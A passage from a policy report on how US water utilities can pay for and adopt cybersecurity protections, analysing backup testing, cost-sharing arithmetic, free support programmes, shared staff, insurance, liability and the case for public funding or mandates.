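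Testing only a few backups can also give false reassurance. If eight of a utility's 40 backups are faulty and staff test five at random, there is a 31 per cent chance that all five will work. If they test ten, the chance that all ten will work is 8 per cent. Testing a different ten every three months would cover all 40 within a year.

Checks on paperwork are cheaper, but a utility learns less from them. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) gives an organisation a failing score if it has not updated its data recovery process for more than twelve months. This is a useful minimum, but a utility could update the document every year and still have backups that do not load.

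The utility should run at least one test without its most experienced operator. If only a few veterans understand the control network, as in Juneau, an attack could easily come while they are on holiday. If nobody else can start the pumps in the test, the utility needs to write down what the veterans know and have someone else practise it.

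## Paying for protection and getting it adopted without a mandate

Drills, spare controllers and safer pumps cost money, and the utility that pays for them gets only part of the benefit. This is one reason protections that engineers have understood for decades go unused. Another is that many utilities have nobody to install them, which money alone does not solve.

### A safeguard that nobody buys

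Suppose an attack would cause an outage that costs a water utility $2 million in repairs and lost sales and costs its customers $50 million, mostly through closed businesses. A $3 million safeguard would prevent the outage.

| | Utility alone | Utility and customers together |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented | $2 million | $52 million |
| Cost of the safeguard | $3 million | $3 million |
| Result | $1 million worse off | $49 million better off |

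The utility does not buy the safeguard, although society would gain $49 million if it did. A subsidy of just over $1 million would be enough to make the utility buy it.

This assumes that the attack is certain. If the chance is only 10 per cent over the safeguard's life, the safeguard saves the utility $200,000 on average and saves everyone together $5.2 million. It is still worth its $3 million price, but somebody other than the utility has to pay $2.8 million of that. Outsiders therefore have to pay nearly the whole cost of protection against rare disasters. If the chance is below about 6 per cent, the safeguard costs more than it saves everyone together.

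Many American water utilities belong to the towns they serve, so the council ought to count its residents' losses as its own. In a town of 40,000 people, the safeguard costs $75 per resident. But voters notice a higher water bill and never see the outage that the safeguard prevented. According to The Record's *Water utilities group partners with DEF CON offshoot for Water Watch Center*, groups such as the National Rural Water Association fought federal cybersecurity rules because utilities would have had to raise their prices.

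*The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* explains that one organisation's security spending also protects others, so each has a reason to spend too little and rely on the rest. If two utilities share a control network, an intruder can enter through either one, so the first to secure its half gains little until the second does the same.

### Sheltering behind larger targets

Peterson and colleagues described a similar problem among software developers in 2017. Attackers mostly went after large, established systems, so releasing late was a bigger risk to a small project than weak security. By the time the project was big enough to attract attackers, it had the resources to manage its weaknesses without removing them.

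The claim that a 3 per cent overhead can block wide adoption was made without supporting measurements. It is more plausible for cloud companies than for utilities. A cloud company with 10,000 servers would need about 300 more to make up for a 3 per cent slowdown. A programmable logic controller that takes 100 milliseconds to read its sensors and adjust the pump filling a tank would take 103, too small a delay to affect how the tank fills. For a utility, the price of new equipment and the fear of breaking a working plant are probably bigger obstacles.

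They proposed "genetic takeover", a term from biology. Developers grow a secure system inside the existing one, so the two don't have to compete, until the new system is common enough to replace the old one. Personal computers displaced mainframes in roughly this way. Google's gradual move from C and C++ to Rust in Android is a more recent example.

Replacement is slower in a waterworks. A utility that has 45 PLCs and keeps each for 15 years buys three a year, so after five years it will have replaced only 15. It can get more protection from those 15 replacements by starting with the PLCs that could do the most harm, whatever their age.

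The paper predicted a rush back to familiar techniques after a major breach, and this has largely happened. After the July 2026 attacks on water systems, governments and companies mainly offered monitoring, assessments and help with repairs. But the paper's claim that such techniques "do not and cannot work" was too harsh, since good ordinary practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks the NCSC had seen.

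They also predicted that obscurity would stop protecting small systems once attack software could find new flaws by itself. Small systems have lost that protection, and Greig (2026), in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity*, reports that more than 100 American water utilities were breached. But the attackers did not need new flaws, because so many controllers were exposed to the internet.

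The paper's more hopeful prediction, that constant attacks would eliminate insecure systems early and leave room for secure ones, has not come true for utilities. The paper described this as happening with cryptocurrencies. But a town's waterworks has no rival to lose customers to, as a hacked start-up might, so it can carry on with the same controllers.

### Free tools for a few utilities

Several programmes now give American utilities free help. Project Watershed 250 began in Texas on 31 August 2026. According to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems*, the state's cybersecurity agency leads the project with the EPA and CISA as partners, and 13 technology companies provide services. In October the consulting firm Accenture (2026) announced a foundation with Dragos and the SANS Institute, which trains security workers. S&P Global reports that the American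 Public Power Association assesses the office and control systems of community-owned electricity companies and gives the best a diamond, platinum or gold rating. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* describes an earlier pilot that gave water utilities training and a personal coach.

| Programme | Who pays | Whom it reaches | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Watershed 250 | Technology companies and government | Some of Texas's 7,400 public water systems and 3,000 wastewater plants | No target for the number of utilities |
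| Accenture, Dragos and SANS foundation | The three founders, about $10 million in money and services | Up to 500 of more than 50,000 eligible utilities | Too new to judge |
| Public power association's programme | US Department of Energy | Community-owned electricity companies that apply | Ratings show preparation, not attacks prevented |
| Cyber Readiness Institute pilot | Microsoft and the institute | Aimed at up to 200 water utilities | 72 began and 43 finished |

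The foundation has about $20,000 for each utility and can reach 1 per cent of those eligible. Helping all of them at the same rate would cost $1 billion. Its founders also stand to gain, because each participating utility will learn to use Dragos software and Accenture agreed in 2026 to buy a majority of Dragos, according to ITPro's *Accenture snaps up majority stake in Dragos, acquires runZero and NetRise*. A small utility should probably accept the offer anyway, after asking what the software would cost if the free access ended.

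In Texas, participating utilities can get hands-on help with repairs as well as assessments, according to Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot* (2026). This is a better design than an assessment alone, which identifies problems but doesn't help the utility fix them. The length of the pilot is unclear. Axios gives it as six months, but MeriTalk's *ONCD Plans to Expand Project Watershed 250 to Other Sectors* reports that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, spoke of 60 days. The official announcement gave neither an end date nor the number of participating utilities, according to MeriTalk's *White House Launches Program to Secure Water Systems in Texas*. If 200 joined, they would be about 2 per cent of the state's water and wastewater systems.

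The Cyber Readiness Institute's pilot provides the best evidence on how utilities respond to free help. Its staff phoned more than 1,000 utilities and spoke at conferences, but only 72 started the course. It was meant to take about six weeks, but most participants needed much longer. Twenty-nine dropped out, and the institute does not know why. When asked what might stop them from acting on the training, participants most often named a lack of security staff (26 answers) and a lack of money (24). Some were their utility's only employee. More than 90 per cent of those surveyed said they understood the basics better, but the institute did not test whether their utilities had become harder to attack.

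Utilities that heard about the course from a trade association were more likely to finish it. New York also lets wastewater operators count the course as four hours of the training they need to renew their licences. Operators have to do those hours anyway, so the security course takes little extra time.

The institute concludes that free material is not enough without people to help apply it. John Watters made the same complaint about federal advisories after the Siemens warning. CISA's cuts have made such help scarcer. Besides losing regional staff, the agency has cut funding to the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center and other associations that gave hands-on help, according to the institute. CISA now relies more on its own free services. The institute expects the cuts to hurt small utilities but has not measured the effect.

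### Volunteers and shared staff

DEF CON Franklin, an offshoot of a hacker conference, recruited 450 volunteers and matched many of them with water utilities in seven states. The volunteers help with basic tasks such as listing the devices on a network or setting up multi-factor authentication, according to Scientific American. The work was useful, but even if every volunteer helped two utilities, they would reach only 0.6 per cent of the country's roughly 150,000 water systems.

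The organisers therefore changed their approach. In August 2026 they and the National Rural Water Association opened the Water Watch Center, which pays security companies to watch utilities' networks for intruders. The service is free to utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people. By late November the Center was helping utilities in 26 states (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*), though the number of states is a poor guide to how many utilities have joined. The charity Craig Newmark Philanthropies supports the project, according to Defendify (2026), one of the paid companies.

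Unlike volunteers, monitoring companies can watch thousands of networks. But when the software finds a problem, the company sends the utility a report, and the utility must fix the problem itself or ask for a volunteer, as Channel Dive explains. Monitoring is therefore of little use when nobody is available to respond, such as overnight.

Charitable donors can start such a service quickly, but someone has to pay for the monitoring every year, and donors may lose interest. They may get more for their money by funding work that needs doing only once and that everyone can then use. For instance, a donor could fund a proof for an open-source program that checks commands to a PLC, or a tested design for a cheap pump cut-off.

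Shared staff would fill the gap more directly. Suppose a security engineer costs $150,000 a year. To hire one alone, a utility with 3,000 customers would have to charge each of them $50 a year. If 15 such utilities share the engineer, each customer pays $3.33 and each utility gets about 130 hours of work a year. That is enough to test backups, look for exposed controllers and run a drill, while a monitoring company watches the systems at night.

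Texas already has regional security teams based at universities, where students gain experience by helping organisations that lack experts, according to MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026). The teams are a promising source of staff, but students leave when they graduate, and there is little evidence yet on how well the teams protect water plants.

Speakers at the security conference MeriTalk covered also suggested encouraging data centre companies to share the costs, because data centres need local water for cooling. If an outage were certain, and one company would bear $10 million of the $50 million in customers' losses, that company would gain by buying the whole $3 million safeguard itself. But few small towns have such a customer.

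### The open letter of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, more than 100 companies warned in an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months. They urged every organisation to treat its defences as an emergency. They also called on security companies to make AI tools usable for operators of essential services, governments to pay for defence where staff or money is lacking, and AI companies to provide model access, training and "significant funding".

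The signatories made no financial commitments in the letter. IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) quotes the security adviser Wolfgang Goerlich, who counted 116 signatories and found no hospital or water utility among them. In September, OpenAI funded part of what the letter called for through Daybreak for America, but mainly by subsidising access to its own models.

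Many of the letter's signatories sell the remedies it recommends, so if governments followed its advice, some of the money would go to companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. That is a good reason to check whether a utility needs a new product, but it doesn't justify dismissing the warning. Banks and insurers also signed, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026), and they stand to lose from attacks. Some of the advice, such as removing excessive permissions, requires no purchase.

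Summer Craze Fowler, another adviser quoted by IANS, objects that access to the best models does not help an operator whose staff do not know how to use them. Fowler would prefer a corps of trained defenders. IANS does see one realistic use for free access at an understaffed utility, having a model sort the list of known flaws by urgency. The utility's engineer would still need to check the order.

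### Buying together

Buyers pay for security through higher prices, and a small buyer has little influence over what manufacturers offer. Suppose adding a replaceable update check to a PLC would cost the manufacturer $2 million. If one utility ordered 40 PLCs, the change would add $50,000 to the price of each. If 100 utilities wrote the same requirement into their contracts and ordered 4,000 between them, it would add $500 to each.

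The EPA published a checklist for such purchases in October 2025. But the Cyber Readiness Institute finds that utilities struggle to apply scattered guidance, so a state purchasing office or trade association could help more by negotiating one contract that any utility can use. Joint buying raises the risk of a common-mode failure, because it encourages neighbouring utilities to choose the same controller. The contract could reduce this risk by offering several products that meet its terms.

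There is little direct evidence that purchasing terms have prevented attacks, and they apply only to new equipment. Funders can introduce them sooner by attaching them to grants, as Idaho did when it encouraged water projects to commit to cyber-informed engineering.

### Has insurance made anyone safer?

Cyber insurance was worth nearly $15 billion worldwide in 2025, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. Insurers could in theory act as private inspectors by charging careless customers more, but a customer who knows that an insurer will cover the losses from an attack has less reason to prevent one. *On the Role of Risk Perceptions in Cyber Insurance Contracts* (2022) shows mathematically that insurance increases spending on protection under certain conditions. One is that the insurer understands the likely harm better than the customer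 does, so it can write a contract that rewards the right precautions.

The evidence is encouraging but weak, and much of it comes from the industry:

- The Geneva Association (2026), a think tank for insurers, finds that they pay claims and influence their customers' security. It also accepts that market realities may blunt this influence.
- The average claim at the insurer Coalition fell by 19 per cent in 2025, while the frequency of claims rose by 3 per cent, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). Together these mean that the cost per customer fell by about 17 per cent. Coalition credits better security and faster response, but the figures include no comparison with uninsured companies.
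- Organisations that rehearse their response to an attack are 13 per cent less likely to suffer a serious one, as Recamara, in *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims*, reports from data held by the broker Marsh. Rehearsals may deserve some of the credit, but well-run organisations are also more likely to hold them.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) finds that most cyber insurance policies encourage customers to manage the consequences of a breach more than to prevent one, and that many small businesses and local governments have no cover.

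Even a perfect insurance policy would not solve the incentive problem. It covers the utility's $2 million loss, but not the customers' $50 million unless they can sue the utility for it. If the chance of an outage is 1 per cent a year, the insurer expects to pay $20,000 a year. It could lower the premium by about that much if the utility installed the $3 million safeguard, so the safeguard would take 150 years to pay for itself. Insurance works better for a $5,000 measure that halves the risk, because the utility would recover the cost within six months.

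### Why insurers leave out the worst attacks

Insurers can cope with large losses if they are independent. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. It will pay about $100 million in a typical year and almost never more than $140 million. If the claims would instead all come from a flaw in one product that every customer uses, the insurer usually pays nothing but has a 1 per cent chance of owing $10 billion. In Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), an executive at the broker Aon made this point about failures at AI companies, saying that the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million but not 10,000 linked claims.

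Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, thinks such linked losses exceed what private companies can bear, according to Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*. If insurers had to pay even the lower estimate of losses in the Lloyd's blackout scenario, $243 billion, the bill would be about 16 times the size of the entire cyber insurance market in 2025.

Attacks by states are especially likely to produce linked losses. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine that spread to companies around the world. It led to years of lawsuits over whether war exclusions applied. Courts sometimes sided with the customers, and insurers responded by rewriting their policies, as TechTarget's *Why cyber insurance won't cover the next generation of attacks* recounts. In 2022 Lloyd's required its insurers to exclude catastrophic attacks by states so that they could still pay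 other claims, according to DCOD's *Cyberassurance : les conflits de 2026 durcissent les clauses de guerre* (2026).

A utility may not know for months whether such an exclusion applies, because governments can be slow to say who carried out an attack, as they were after the July 2026 water attacks. The exclusions also give insurers less reason to push for better security, because an insurer that will not pay for a city-wide disaster gains nothing by asking for a device that prevents one.

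### Making the careless pay

Civil liability could close the gap that insurance leaves. If customers could recover their $50 million in court, the utility would face the full $52 million loss and would buy the safeguard. Liability is only partly non-regulatory, because the state imposes the duty of care but leaves enforcement to the people harmed.

The threat is weaker in practice because a utility with $5 million cannot lose more than that, even if it owes $50 million. At a 10 per cent chance of an outage, its expected loss is $500,000, so the $3 million safeguard again looks too expensive. If the town owns the utility, the customers who win damages may also have to fund them through their own bills or taxes.

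Customers must also show that the utility fell short of a reasonable standard, and voluntary advice may help them do so. In *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring warns that CISA's advice on isolation and recovery, though not binding, will be hard to ignore in lawsuits and insurance disputes after an incident. The firm sells help preparing for such disputes, and it cites no case in which a court has used the advice this way.

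Liability is better suited to manufacturers, which usually have more money and can repair a flaw for every customer at once. However, their contracts often limit what a buyer can recover. A joint purchasing contract could remove some of those limits in exchange for a higher price.

### Where voluntary adoption runs out

A utility has good reason to take a controller off the internet voluntarily, since the work may take a few hours and prevents a loss it would otherwise bear itself. It has little reason to buy the $3 million safeguard, and the voluntary programmes are far too small to buy it for every utility. These programmes also attract the utilities most willing to improve, so an attacker can still choose among the hundreds that never returned the Cyber Readiness Institute's call.

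The water industry has moved towards accepting this. A week after the July attacks, the American Water Works Association's *AWWA urges expanded U.S. cybersecurity support, measures* (2026) called for federal money and backed a bill to create an independent body that would develop minimum requirements under the EPA's oversight. An industry may prefer rules it helps to write, but it seldom asks for rules if it believes voluntary measures are enough.

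Public money is the only realistic option where water systems lack staff. The United States has more than 50,000 community water systems, and 91 per cent of them serve fewer than 10,000 people. Providing one engineer for every 15 of these small systems would mean hiring about 3,000 people. If each costs $150,000 a year, the total would be roughly $455 million a year, or less than $1.50 per American. The $10 million from Accenture, Dragos and SANS would cover eight days. The government could start with the Department of Agriculture's "circuit riders", who already travel between rural water systems to give technical help. The association supports a bill to add cybersecurity to their work.

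A mandate makes more sense where customers would gain from a protection and can afford it, but the utility still does not buy it. At a 10 per cent chance of an outage, the $3 million safeguard saves customers $5 million on average, so they gain even if they pay for all of it. Small towns have more trouble affording protection, because many protections cost about the same whatever the size of the town. A $100,000 system costs $2.50 per person in a town of 40,000 and $200 per person in a town of 500. The Record reports that New York deals with this by combining cybersecurity rules for water systems with grants that pay for the required equipment. Both are needed because some utilities would never apply for a grant on their own, and some towns could not afford to follow the rules without one.
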